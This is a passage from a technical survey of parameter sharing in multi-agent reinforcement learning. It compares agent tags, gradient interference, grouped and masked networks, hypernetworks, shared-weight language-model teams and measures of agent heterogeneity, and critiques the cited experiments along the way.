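When agents observe images, the designer has to decide how to write the tag into the picture. Terry and colleagues compared five options in five games, using one shared network trained with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method:

- no tag, as a control
- an extra image channel with a checkerboard pattern that depends on the agent's type
- extra channels that are entirely black or entirely white, depending on type
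- an extra channel with a copy of the image, inverted for some types
- the inverted image in place of the original for some types

A black or white channel shifts a first-layer unit's input by the same amount at every position, much as a tag number does. Inverting the image reverses the sign of each pixel's difference from mid-grey. This works much like multiplying the observation by the tag, which lets a single unit solve the task of the robots facing east and west.

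Terry and colleagues included the kind of tag in an automated search over batch size, network size and similar settings. For each game they re-evaluated the ten best combinations, ten times each in most games and five times each in Prospector, a game in which miners and bankers cooperate to collect gold. For three of the games, the table shows the best average reward among those ten combinations for each kind of tag. A dash means that none of the ten used that tag.

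| Game | No tag | Checkerboard | Black or white | Inverted copy added | Inverted image instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospector | – | – | 40.1 | 12.2 | 5.8 |
| Pong | – | −20.9 | – | −18.5 | −20.9 |
| Entombed Cooperative | 5.8 | 6.3 | – | 4.1 | 4.9 |

They recommend inversion as a starting point because it did adequately everywhere. The results support this only modestly. In Prospector, the one game tested with different kinds of agent, the black or white channels scored more than three times as high as the best inversion. In Pong, every setting scored close to the minimum of −21, losing nearly every point to the game's built-in player. In Entombed Cooperative, the two agents are identical, and six of the ten best settings had no tag.

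A tag may also be missing from the top ten only because the search rarely tried it. Terry and colleagues also disclose that a software bug sometimes delayed observations by one frame. They considered it unlikely to matter and did not repeat the experiments, which would have been expensive. The evidence is firmer that one network, with padding and tags, could learn to control both of Prospector's kinds of agent, which have different observations and actions.

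### Conflict inside trained networks

Several groups have measured interference directly, commonly as the cosine between two agents' gradients. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. *HyperMARL* measured it in a game that rewards agents for choosing different actions. Each agent observed the whole team's previous actions and received a one-hot index. The agents' gradients had negative cosines, so they partly cancelled.

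The researchers then removed the observations and kept only the index. The cosines rose to nearly zero, and the network scored higher for every team size tested. With only a one-hot index as input, each agent has its own weights in the first layer, so there is much less room for conflict between agents. These results held even for teams of up to four, where the observations are small, so observation size can't be the whole explanation. However, the game favors the index-only network because a fixed assignment of actions to agents is optimal and requires no observations. In most tasks, removing them would severely hurt performance.

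Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GradPS*, call a neuron futile if conflicts between agents cancel its update, as happened to the observation weight above. They found that futile neurons slow learning and make the agents' behaviour less diverse. To fix this, they give conflicting groups of agents their own copies of these neurons.

A neuron can also be active for one agent and inactive for another. *PRIME* (2026) tracked three simulated drones that provide emergency communications and share a policy network. For each drone, between 35% and 55% of the neurons in the first policy layer were dormant (nearly inactive). The percentage differed visibly between drones, as did the set of dormant neurons, so a rule that resets dormant neurons would reset different ones depending on which drone's observations it used. The network may have partly divided its neurons among the agents, but different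 observations alone could also produce this pattern.

The same conflict can arise with a single agent whose task has several phases. *Phase-Aware Mixture of Experts for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the gradients from phases such as exploring and handling objects, and scored their conflict by the average size of the negative cosines between them. With one policy for all phases, the score stayed between 0.4 and 0.8 during training and settled around 0.45, while with separate expert modules it fell to almost zero by epoch 50.

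The final value of 0.45 is weaker evidence than it seems. When a shared network converges, its average gradient is zero, so the gradients of two equally weighted phases must either vanish or point in exactly opposite directions. The cosine ignores their size, so a high score late in training can occur even when there is almost nothing left to gain in either phase. High scores early in training are more informative because there is still a lot to learn in both phases.

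### What sharing gives in return

Interference has to be weighed against the extra experience that sharing provides. *Parameter Sharing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) put the learning speedup at nearly $N$ times for $N$ agents. In *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications*, Mavroudis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) recommend sharing when interactions between agents are simple, and suggest trying sharing with an index first, as a strong benchmark.

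The factor of $N$ holds only if the agents' gradients agree. In the example with two robots, the pooled gradient for the output weight $v$ was a tenth of what each robot would have had alone. Other parts of a network can gain the full factor. Both robots have to find the free bay in a camera image before the direction they face matters, so the layers that detect bays receive similar gradients from both.

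*HPS* splits the gradient on a weight vector into a part that changes the vector's direction, which determines the pattern a unit responds to, and a part that changes its length, which determines how strongly the unit responds. Different agents' gradients largely agreed on direction but disagreed substantially on length, which suggests that agents often need the same features at different strengths.

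Another argument for sharing is that training has a smaller set of policies to search. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* bounds the amount of experience that $K$ agents with separate weights need to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward. If their subtasks depend on one another, the bound grows roughly like

$$\frac{K^2 \,(d_1 + \dots + d_K)}{\varepsilon^2} ,$$

where $d_i$ is the number of trainable weights of agent $i$. Five separate networks of size $d$ count as $5d$, whereas a single shared network has only $d$ weights to fit. If the subtasks are independent, only the largest $d_i$ counts, and one shared network of the same size would gain nothing by this measure.

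The bound assumes that training finds the policy with the highest reward on the data, whatever algorithm is used. It therefore doesn't account for interference, which is a failure to find that policy. A shared network may need less data in theory and still end up with a worse policy in practice.

### Full sharing, an index, or no sharing

*Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (2021) compared its method with three designs that many later papers use as baselines: separate networks, one shared network, and one shared network that also receives an agent index. It calls the shared network without an index naive because the agents can never learn to behave differently, but that is true only when their observations are the same.

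*Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) covers the permutation game, in which each of $n$ agents picks one of $n$ actions and the team earns a reward only if all the actions differ. The game has $n!$ optimal solutions, and mixing two of them usually fails. Without an agent index, the best shared policy chooses uniformly at random and succeeds with probability $n!/n^n$, which is 0.5 for two agents, 0.09 for four and 0.0004 for ten. Fu, Yu and colleagues prove that policy gradients with separate policies converge to an optimal solution in such games.

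*HyperMARL* compared all three designs in the specialisation game described above, which rewards different actions, and in a synchronisation game, which rewards identical ones. Each episode lasted ten steps, and each network trained for 10,000 steps with a basic policy-gradient algorithm. The table shows average rewards over ten runs with different random seeds.

| Agents | Different actions: separate | Shared | Shared + index | Identical actions: separate | Shared | Shared + index |
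|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

In the game that rewards different actions, the shared network without an index scored $1/n$ for $n$ agents, up to rounding, in every run. The index roughly doubled that score for eight and 16 agents, but the network remained far below separate networks, although it could represent the same policies. In the game that rewards identical actions, the index lowered the score from a perfect 1.00 to 0.55 with 16 agents. The network had to learn to ignore the index. Separate networks scored only 0.07 in this game, because 16 independent learners have to settle on the same action.

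The short training exaggerates the gaps. With 16 agents, even the separate networks reached only 0.64 out of a possible 1, so none of the designs that could specialise had finished learning. But the same researchers trained teams of four for 20 million steps on Dispersion, where simulated robots must spread out to different targets, and shared networks with an index still struggled while separate networks did well.

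#### When one agent's bad update reaches everybody

Training can also run into trouble for reasons other than opposing goals. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (Le and Ta, 2026) studies HAPPO, an algorithm that updates the agents one after another. To account for the changes that earlier agents have just made, each agent multiplies its estimate of an action's benefit by a ratio for each earlier agent, the new probability of that agent's action divided by the old one.

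The product of many ratios can become very large. Le and Ta construct a game in which the expected product is at least $1.5^{m-1}/2$ for the $m$-th agent, or about 328 for the 17th. When they trained 17 agents to control the joints of a simulated humanoid, the variance of these estimates reached a million. They cap the product at 1, which keeps the variance bounded regardless of the number of agents but makes the estimate less accurate.

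Most of their experiments use separate networks, where a bad update harms only the agent that made it, but in a shared network it changes every agent's policy. They tested the shared case on three StarCraft maps with four algorithms. HAPPO varied the most between runs on every map, and on MMM2 some runs never converged. The capped version was the most stable and performed competitively with the rest.

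Le and Ta introduce these maps as homogeneous, but the team on MMM2 consists of Marines, Marauders and a Medivac, while the other two maps have a single kind of unit each. The failures occurred on the mixed team, which fits the account of interference. The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers report only that they used at least three seeds, and they did not run separate networks on the same maps. The experiment shows that sharing can spread instability, but not whether the shared networks did worse than separate ones would have.

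### Language models that play several roles

In a team of language models, each agent's instructions serve as its type, and the same model may be prompted as a planner in one call and a worker in the next. The symmetric start from the first example doesn't apply here, because a pretrained model already responds differently when asked to solve a problem than when asked to check an answer. The roles usually have different observations too, since a checker reads someone else's solution. There should therefore be less outright cancellation than in a freshly initialised network.

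*Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization* (MATPO, 2025) trains one model as both planner and worker. The model makes several attempts at each user query as planner, and for each attempt it also writes the worker texts for the subtasks the planner assigned. The algorithm scores each planner attempt by the accuracy of its final answer relative to the other attempts at that query. It gives the same score to the attempt's worker texts and puts the texts of both roles into one batch.

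*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, reports that this gives an 18.38% improvement over a single agent. That comparison measures the benefit of dividing the task into roles. It doesn't show how much performance is lost by sharing weights, which would require a second model trained only as the worker. In the pooled batch, a planner that hands out five subtasks contributes one planner text and five worker texts, so unless the loss corrects for this, the workers have more influence on the shared weights.

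Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, did compare the two designs. They trained three kinds of team, on mathematics and on programming, with models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights:

- In the evaluator team, a generator writes an answer, and an evaluator accepts it or sends it back for revision.
- In the voting team, three voters answer independently, and an aggregator chooses among their answers or combines them.
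- In the orchestrator team, an orchestrator writes a plan, three workers propose solutions, and a synthesiser writes the final answer.

Each combination ran once with a shared policy for all roles and once with a policy per role, for a total of 36 runs. The large pretrained model stayed frozen and training changed only an adapter, a small set of added weights, so even the separate policies shared most of their weights. Every role received the same reward, which depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

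Separate adapters learned faster in nearly every pair of runs and reached a higher peak in most. The gaps were clearest in mathematics. On programming tasks, at the same number of steps, separate adapters were clearly ahead only for the evaluator team with the two smaller models. Each run used a single seed, and Zeng and colleagues treat differences of less than about two points as ties.

#### Short answers and large gradients

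Zeng and colleagues found that shared learning was slow more because of how the loss weights the agents' texts than because the agents' goals conflict. Suppose three voters each write 2,000 tokens (word fragments) and the aggregator writes 50. The training loss averages over the tokens within each text and then over the texts, so the aggregator's text gets a quarter of the weight in the loss, although it contains less than 1% of the tokens.

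A role with a shorter output can have an even larger share of the gradient, probably because an average over 50 tokens smooths out less variation than one over 2,000. On mathematics tasks, the role that decides the final answer had well over an equal share at every checkpoint measured, so the roles that solve the problems learned slowly. On programming tasks, the shares stayed near equal, which fits the smaller difference between the two designs there.

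A control experiment supports this account. In one shared run, which trained the voting team on mathematics with the 1.7-billion-weight model, Zeng and colleagues scaled each role's loss by the average length of its texts. The shared policy then learned almost as fast as the separate ones and peaked at about the same accuracy. Its voters closed more than half of their early gap to the separately trained voters. The imbalance is like that between the 90 couriers and 10 glass carriers, except that text lengths set the proportions, perhaps without the designer noticing.

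Separate adapters learned faster, but several of their runs declined after their peak, including the voting and orchestrator teams on mathematics with the two larger models. The decline came from the voters and workers. Three of them share one adapter, so that adapter took three optimisation steps for every step of the aggregator's, and its outputs became increasingly random. The shared runs with the 1.7-billion-weight model stayed at their peak over the same period, but the reweighted shared run declined like the separate ones. Merging the three steps into one delayed the decline without slowing learning. The slow learning of a shared policy therefore helped prevent the decline, and a team that learns faster has to control the step size in some other way.

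Neither design reliably beat the simpler method of training one model alone and then using it in every role of the untrained team. With the largest model on mathematics, the three shared policies scored 6 to 12 points below this baseline. Only the evaluator team with separate adapters beat this baseline, on mathematics at every model size and on programming at the two smaller sizes. With the 1.7-billion-weight model on mathematics, that team scored 57.6%, compared with 49.9% for a single response from the model trained alone.

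The evaluator in that team had learned to send back answers that hit the length limit, and the generator had learned to finish them on the next turn. Much of the team's advantage came from the extra length, since a single trained model with a longer limit closed most of the gap at the two larger sizes.

Results from other teams of language-model agents are mixed too. Zeng and colleagues report that with AT-GRPO, the training method from the 2025 paper *Stronger-MAS*, shared policies worked better than role-specific ones for some tasks and model sizes but not others.

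## Sharing only part of the network

Zeng and colleagues trained separate adapters for their language-model teams, but these still shared a large frozen model. Many other designs also fall between one network for all agents and one network per agent. They differ in which weights the agents share, and therefore in how many weights the team must train and how differently its agents can act.

### One network per group

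A designer can sort the agents into groups and give each group its own network. For example, a team of ten robots made up of forklifts and vacuum cleaners would need two networks instead of ten. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* describes a way to find the groups automatically.

Before training starts, the agents act at random and the program records their observations, actions and rewards. An encoder network turns each agent's index into an embedding, a list of five numbers. A decoder network takes the embedding together with the agent's observation and action, and predicts the reward and the next observation. The index can reach the decoder only through the embedding, so the embedding has to contain whatever makes this agent's rewards or movements differ from the others'. Agents that follow the same rules usually get nearly the same embedding.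 K-means clustering then groups agents with similar embeddings, and the agents in each group train one shared policy.

In 2021, the researchers compared this design with the usual alternatives. In one task, agents had to move to the landmark of their own colour but could not see that colour. In another, warehouse robots earned a reward only for delivering the right kind of shelf. The table shows the best average returns, where higher is better.

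| Task | Separate networks | One per group | One network | One network + index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 agents, five colours | −388 | −379 | −1,339 | −722 |
| 16 warehouse robots, two kinds | 0.3 | 32.3 | 1.0 | 21.3 |
| Ten StarCraft units, three kinds | 72 | 179 | 129 | 168 |

Separate networks did well on the landmark task, where every step gives a useful reward. They learned almost nothing in the warehouse, because a single robot rarely delivers the right shelf by chance. When eight robots train one network, they all learn from any robot's lucky delivery.

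To test whether the network with an index was too small to hold several behaviours, the researchers widened it until it had about as many weights as separate networks for each colour would have in total. It still failed on the landmark task, which suggests that the cause was interference rather than too few weights.

Too many groups did little harm in the warehouse, but too few lowered the returns. A single group is equivalent to full sharing, although the paper describes it as equivalent to no sharing.

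Grouping by rules fails when agents with the same rules need different behaviour. Two identical charging robots have the same rewards and movements, so they go in the same group. The group's policy receives no index, so in the bay game with one attempt the robots can again do no better than choose at random. The groups are also fixed before the agents learn anything. If two agents have the same job early in an episode and different jobs later, random play may never reach the point where their jobs differ.

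### Masks over one network

*Adaptive Parameter Sharing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2023) uses the same embeddings and groups but shares one network among all agents. A second network with fixed random weights turns each group's average embedding into a number between 0 and 1 for every hidden unit. Units with a number above 0.2 stay on for that group, and the others output zero. Because the second network isn't trained, the method has no more trainable weights than a single shared network. With 30 agents in three groups, a separate network for each agent would require 30 times as many, and one for each group would require three times as many.

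The groups may still overlap a lot. If the fixed network's outputs follow a standard normal distribution before they are squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, about 92% of the units stay on for each group. Two groups with unrelated masks then share about 84% of the units, where their gradients can still conflict. In Li, Lou and colleagues' tests, separate networks did best on the landmark task, with the masks close behind, and the masks did best in a foraging game. In the warehouse, everything except a single untagged network performed about equally. This conflicts with the 2021 result, where separate networks nearly failed. Different team sizes may explain the conflict.

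Li, Pan and Zhang (2024), in *Kaleidoscope*, learned the masks during training and applied them to single weights instead of whole units. Agent $i$ has its own threshold for every weight $k$ of the shared network $\theta_0$:

$$\theta_i^{(k)} = \begin{cases} \theta_0^{(k)} & \text{if } |\theta_0^{(k)}| > \sigma(s_i^{(k)}) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $s_i^{(k)}$ is a trainable number and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. An agent with a threshold of 0.3 uses a shared weight of 0.5, while an agent with a threshold of 0.7 does not.

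A mask can remove a weight but can't change its sign. The robots facing east and west need weights of $+1$ and $-1$ on the bay's position, so they can't both use one masked weight, and the network needs some hidden units that only one robot uses. In the extreme case, the masks split the network into separate parts, and each agent has only a fraction of the weights.

Nothing forces the masks to differ, so Li, Pan and Zhang add a bonus to the training objective:

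$$\sum_{i \ne j} \big\lVert \theta_0 \odot (M_i - M_j) \big\rVert_1$$

$M_i$ is agent $i$'s mask, a list of ones and zeros, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The bonus is the total size of the weights that one agent of a pair uses and the other doesn't. It was the most important part of the method, because without it masking made performance worse by leaving each agent with fewer weights. Much of the gain therefore comes from rewarding the agents for being different. The bonus is the same whether or not the task rewards different behaviour, and too large a bonus also hurt performance. Li, Pan and Zhang recommend a bonus coefficient between 0.1 and 1, but their StarCraft runs used 5.

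The method doesn't save memory during training. Every agent has as many thresholds as the network has weights, so ten agents need as many trainable numbers as eleven networks. It does use data more efficiently, because each step of play updates the shared weights once per agent. After training, skipping the weights masked to zero also saves between 10% and 32% of the computation. Li, Pan and Zhang tested at most ten agents. They expect that one mask per agent may fail with hundreds of agents, and suggest one mask per group instead.

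### Rescaling shared patterns

*Prism* needs far fewer numbers per agent. Kim and colleagues write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, a form known as the singular value decomposition:

$$W = \sum_j s_j \, u_j v_j^\top$$

Part $j$ responds to the input pattern $v_j$ and produces the output pattern $u_j$ with strength $s_j$. All agents share the patterns. For some of the parts, about half in the experiments, agent $i$ multiplies the strength by a factor of its own,

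$$m_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{s_j}{\max_k s_k} - \sigma(t_{ij})\right),$$

where $t_{ij}$ is trainable. A factor of zero switches the part off for that agent.

For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, each extra agent adds at most 256 trainable numbers instead of 65,536. The patterns contain about twice as many numbers as the original matrix, so the design needs slightly more numbers than separate networks for two agents, but fewer for three or more.

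Adding so little per agent limits what each agent can do differently. An agent's factors are never negative, so it can't reverse a pattern that another agent uses. It also can't connect input pattern 1 to output pattern 2 if the shared network connects it to output pattern 1. A deeper network can partly overcome these limits by giving different agents different hidden units. *HPS* finds that agents' gradients are more similar in direction than in length, which suggests that agents often need only different strengths of the same patterns.

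Kim and colleagues report that *Prism* stayed competitive with half as many weights as separate networks. Their most informative experiment used a simulated four-legged robot whose joints were divided among four agents. A shared network with an agent index did worst. Writing that network's layers as sums of patterns, without factors per agent, improved performance, and full *Prism* did best. Part of the improvement therefore comes from how the layers are written, not from differences between agents. *Prism* also uses a diversity bonus, and removing it lowered performance substantially on this kind of task. Kim and colleagues tested only algorithms that learn from stored experience, so it is unclear how the method works with PPO or MAPPO.

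### Weights from a second network

*HyperMARL* produces each agent's weights with a hypernetwork. In the simplest version, the weights of agent $i$ are

$$\theta_i = w_i + b ,$$

where $w_i$ is private to the agent and $b$ is common to all. Training adjusts $b$ with the sum of all the agents' gradients and $w_i$ with agent $i$'s gradient alone.

The robots facing east and west have gradients of $+0.25$ and $-0.25$ on the observation weight, which cancel in a fully shared network. With partial sharing, $b$ also stays where it is, but $w_1$ rises and $w_2$ falls, so each robot learns as fast as it would with its own network. Agents whose gradients agree speed each other up. If both gradients were $+0.25$, $b$ would move by 0.5 times the step size and each $w_i$ by 0.25 times the step size, so each robot's weight $b + w_i$ would change three times as fast as it would alone.

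This version saves no memory, because it trains one more set of weights than separate networks do. The other version passes a learned embedding for each agent through a small network with a hidden layer. If that layer has 64 units, the hypernetwork needs about 65 parameters for every weight it produces, so it is smaller than separate networks only for teams of more than about 65 agents. Adding agents hardly increases its size, since each new agent adds only an embedding.

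The hypernetwork receives the agent's identity but not its observation, a separation the researchers consider essential. They support it with an equation that splits the gradient into one factor for the agent and one for its observations, but this equation follows from the chain rule and doesn't prove that training becomes less noisy. Their experiments are better evidence, because performance dropped when they also fed observations to the hypernetwork, both on a simulated humanoid controlled by 17 agents and on the Dispersion task from the previous section.

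On Dispersion, *HyperMARL* matched separate networks, while a shared network with an agent index did worse, even with as many trainable weights as *HyperMARL*. In StarCraft-like battles, where units should mostly behave alike, *HyperMARL* did about as well as full sharing. Its learned embeddings also adapted to the task. They started at right angles to one another (a cosine distance of 1). The average distance fell to 0.88 when four agents had to reach the same target, and stayed about the same, at 1.01, when each had its own.

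The method is sensitive to its settings when agents should act alike. In a battle with 20 units, the best version with four-number embeddings won 45% of games, and full sharing won 42%. At the same learning rate, versions with 64-number embeddings and a hypernetwork width of 64 or more won 9% to 12%.

#### Scores no better than chance

In *HyperMARL*'s specialisation game, an agent earns $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of agents that chose its action, including itself, so it earns 1 if nobody else chose that action. In the synchronisation game, it earns $1/(n-k+1)$, where $n$ is the total number of agents, so it earns 1 if all agents choose the same action.

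The scores in the specialisation game look different beside the score for random play. If all $n$ agents choose at random, each earns on average

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{n}\right)^n .$$

| Agents | Random choice | Separate networks | One network + index | One network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

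With 16 agents, separate networks did no better than random choice. Both shared designs did far worse than random choice for every team size above two. The shared network without an agent index got the lowest possible score, although the paper proves that a shared policy can earn 0.75 with two agents by tossing a coin.

The likely explanation is that the evaluation used each agent's most probable action. A network whose output barely depends on its index gives all the agents nearly the same probabilities, so they all pick the same action. Separate networks start with different random weights, so their agents pick different actions without learning anything. The results still show that the index had too little effect, but they don't show that the separate networks had learned to specialise. In a one-shot version of the game, where agents don't observe earlier actions, the network with an index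 stayed close to the best possible score for up to 32 agents.

*Towards Complete Multi-Agent Coordination Policy Learning via Denoising Maximum Entropy Optimization* tries to strengthen the effect of the agent's identity in another way. Its method, Dspic, learns a role for each agent and uses it to project the agent's observation into a region of the input space that hardly overlaps with the other agents' regions. The paper claims this guarantees that sharing can be optimal. Terry and colleagues proved that an ordinary index already gives that guarantee, so any advantage of the projection must come from easier training. The paper reports faster learning on four benchmarks.

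### Shared perception and separate heads

Road users have to perceive the same streets but move differently. In *SHRED*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars, pedestrians and cyclists together by self-play. All of them share the same encoders, the layers that process the road layout, traffic signals, goals and nearby road users. Each kind of road user then has its own recurrent memory and its own separate output layers for actions and value estimates. Such separate final parts of a network are called heads.

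Cars choose among 12 actions, pedestrians among 50 and cyclists among 49. Each kind of agent has its own output head, so no output has to mean one thing for a car and another for a pedestrian, which was the problem with Marines and Medivacs in StarCraft. The total number of weights, 6.7 million, depends on the number of kinds, not the number of agents. Chang and colleagues also normalise the value estimates separately for each kind, so that a kind with large rewards doesn't dominate the updates.

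They used the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge to measure how closely the simulated motion resembles recorded traffic. The table shows scores on the 2024 edition, where higher is better.

| Version | Overall | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full *SHRED* | 0.721 | 0.742 | 0.724 | 0.672 |
| Same motion model for all | 0.718 | 0.739 | 0.723 | 0.665 |
| Same rewards for all | 0.714 | 0.733 | 0.711 | 0.663 |
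| Same motion model, rewards and network for all | 0.686 | 0.699 | 0.708 | 0.668 |

Sharing only part of the network scores 0.035 higher than full sharing. On the 2023 edition, partial sharing scored 0.631 and full sharing 0.604, a gain of 0.027. Gigaflow, the earlier self-play system with one network for all road users, scored 0.619 on that edition, with scripted pedestrians.

These numbers don't isolate the effect of the heads, because the fully shared version also gives every road user the pedestrians' motion model and the cars' rewards. Cars lost the most, and a car that moves like a pedestrian will look unrealistic whatever its network. Equalising only the motion model lowered the score by 0.003, and equalising only the rewards lowered it by 0.007. The remaining 0.025 of the 0.035 drop could come from sharing the heads or from combining the wrong motion model with the wrong rewards.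 Chang and colleagues report no run that merges only the heads and keeps the correct motion models and rewards.

### Adding agents and types

The designs' parameter counts scale very differently with the number of agents. The table gives the number of trainable parameters in one layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, for three agent types.

| Design | 10 agents | 1,000 agents | What a new agent needs |
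|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 65,536 | 65,536 | a description as input |
| One network per group | 196,608 | 196,608 | a group |
| Fixed unit masks per group | 65,536 | 65,536 | a group |
| Learned weight masks per agent | 720,896 | 65.6 million | 65,536 thresholds |
| Rescaled patterns | 133,888 | 387,328 | 256 thresholds |
| Hypernetwork with 64 hidden units | 4.3 million | 4.3 million | an embedding or a description |
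| Separate networks | 655,360 | 65.5 million | a network |

In *SHRED*, a layer in the shared encoders would need 65,536 numbers and a layer in the heads 196,608, however many agents there are.

Whether a design can interpolate to a new type depends mostly on its input. *HyperMARL* takes an agent index, so a new agent has no embedding and the network can't produce weights for it. *CASH*, the hypernetwork for robot teams from an earlier section, takes the robots' speeds and capacities, so it can handle robots that weren't in its training data. *SHRED* has a separate head for each type of road user and also takes each road user's size, handling and reward weights as input. It can therefore interpolate between a short car and a long one, but an electric scooter would have no head, and the designer would have to treat it as a bicycle or train a new head.

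Grouping makes an agent's network a step function of its continuous type. If the boundary between two groups of dealers lies at a risk aversion of 0.75, dealers at 0.74 and 0.76 use different networks, while dealers at 0.76 and 1 use the same one. A new agent also can't join a group right away, because the encoder identifies agents by index and the program can only learn an embedding for the new agent after it has acted for a while.

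Learned masks and rescaled patterns apply only to a fixed list of agents or kinds of agent. One could average the factors of two *Prism* agents to get a policy for an agent in between, but training does not ensure that this policy behaves sensibly. A small network that computes the factors from a description of the agent would probably fix this with little overhead. It would resemble the feature-wise transformations from the second section.

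### Measuring how different the agents are

A designer who has to choose among these options needs to know how much the agents differ. Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish five kinds of difference, or heterogeneity:

- Observation: two agents perceive the same situation differently.
- Response transition: the same situation changes the two agents' own states differently, for example because one has a lower top speed.
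- Effect transition: the agents affect their surroundings differently, for example because one pushes objects away and the other attracts them.
- Objective: the agents receive different rewards.
- Policy: the agents act differently on the same observation.

Differences in policy result from training, while the other four are properties of the game.

By these definitions, the smallest difference makes two agents heterogeneous, so Hu, Pu and colleagues also define a distance. Each kind of difference has a function $F$ that gives the probability of an outcome in situation $x$, such as the reward or the next position. The distance between agents $i$ and $j$ is

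$$d_{ij}^F = \int D\big[F_i(\cdot \mid x),\, F_j(\cdot \mid x)\big]\, p(x)\, dx ,$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are and $p(x)$ is how often the situation occurs. Suppose two robots move identically except on ice, where one slides two metres further. If 5% of all steps take place on ice, and $D$ is the distance between the end points, the robots are $0.05 \cdot 2 = 0.1$ metres apart. If the robots learn to avoid ice, the distance falls to zero although the robots themselves haven't changed.

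When the functions are unknown, as they usually are, the method trains a network to predict outcomes from the situation and the agent's index, then compares the network's internal representations of the two agents in situations from the training data. It can also combine all the properties of the game into one distance. In a test with two groups of two agents, this distance was much smaller within groups than between them, and the distance between groups grew as the researchers made the groups differ in more ways.

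Hu, Pu and colleagues use the combined distance to regroup agents during training, which the 2021 method could not do. Their algorithm, HetDPS, recomputes the groups at regular intervals and matches each new group to an old one, whose policy it inherits. It performed as well as or better than the alternatives on all the tasks they tried, with the same settings throughout, and trained at 71% of the speed of full sharing. Its results on the landmark task were nearly the same whether it regrouped every 20 updates or every 2,000. This may mean regrouping adds little there, since the agents' colours never change. The computation needed to compare all pairs grows with the square of the number of agents.

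In easy StarCraft battles, the measured differences between agents often didn't match their unit types, but in two harder battles they did. Hu, Pu and colleagues conclude that heterogeneity depends on the task as well as on the agents' abilities.

The distance doesn't directly measure how much agents can share in a given task. If one robot gets twice the reward of another for the same outcomes, their objectives are a positive distance apart, but the same policy may be best for both. The two charging robots are identical in observations, movements, effects and rewards, but still have to act differently. They are a counterexample to Hu, Pu and colleagues' claim that the need for diverse policies comes from differences between the agents in their environment. In their experiments, Hu, Pu and colleagues measured differences even between identical StarCraft units. These may partly reflect real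 roles, but the prediction network receives each unit's index, so it can also represent two identical units differently because their experiences happened to differ.

### When different behaviour pays

A more direct measure is the gap between the best return that separate policies can reach and the best return that one shared policy without an index can reach. *HyperMARL* instead calls a task specialised if its optimal joint policy contains at least two different policies and reassigning them among the agents never raises the return. The second condition always holds, because an optimal joint policy already has the highest possible return. The first can hold even if the task has another optimal joint policy in which all agents behave alike.

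*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) examines what makes this gap positive. For example, two identical robots might each divide one hour between cleaning and sorting. A robot that spends a fraction $x$ of its hour on a task adds some amount to that task's score, and the team's reward depends on the two scores.

| A robot adds | Team reward | Both divide their time evenly | One robot per task | Both on the same task |
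|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | the lower score | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| $x$ | the lower score | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $\sqrt{x}$ | the lower score | 1.41 | 1 | 0 |
| $x^2$ | the higher score | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

Separate policies beat a shared one only in the first row. There, the team needs both tasks done, and doubling the time a robot spends on a task more than doubles what it gets done, perhaps because each task takes time to set up. The best shared policy earns 0.5, even if it chooses at random, while two specialists earn 1. In the second row, specialists do no better than two robots that divide their time. In the third, specialists do worse, because a robot gets less and less out of staying on one task. In the last row, concentrating on one task helps, but only one task counts, so both robots should do the same thing.

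The robots are identical in all four rows and only the reward changes, so measuring differences between the robots cannot show which row applies. A diversity bonus, like those in *Kaleidoscope* and *Prism*, can help in the first row, but in the third it would push the robots from 1.41 toward 1.

In a realistic task, the designer usually can't write down the reward in this form and has to estimate the gap by training. If separate networks earn a clearly higher return than a shared network without an index, the task probably rewards different behaviour. If they earn a lower return, the result is harder to interpret. The warehouse robots with separate networks earned almost nothing because none of them found enough rewards to learn from, even though the two kinds of robot had to deliver different shelves.
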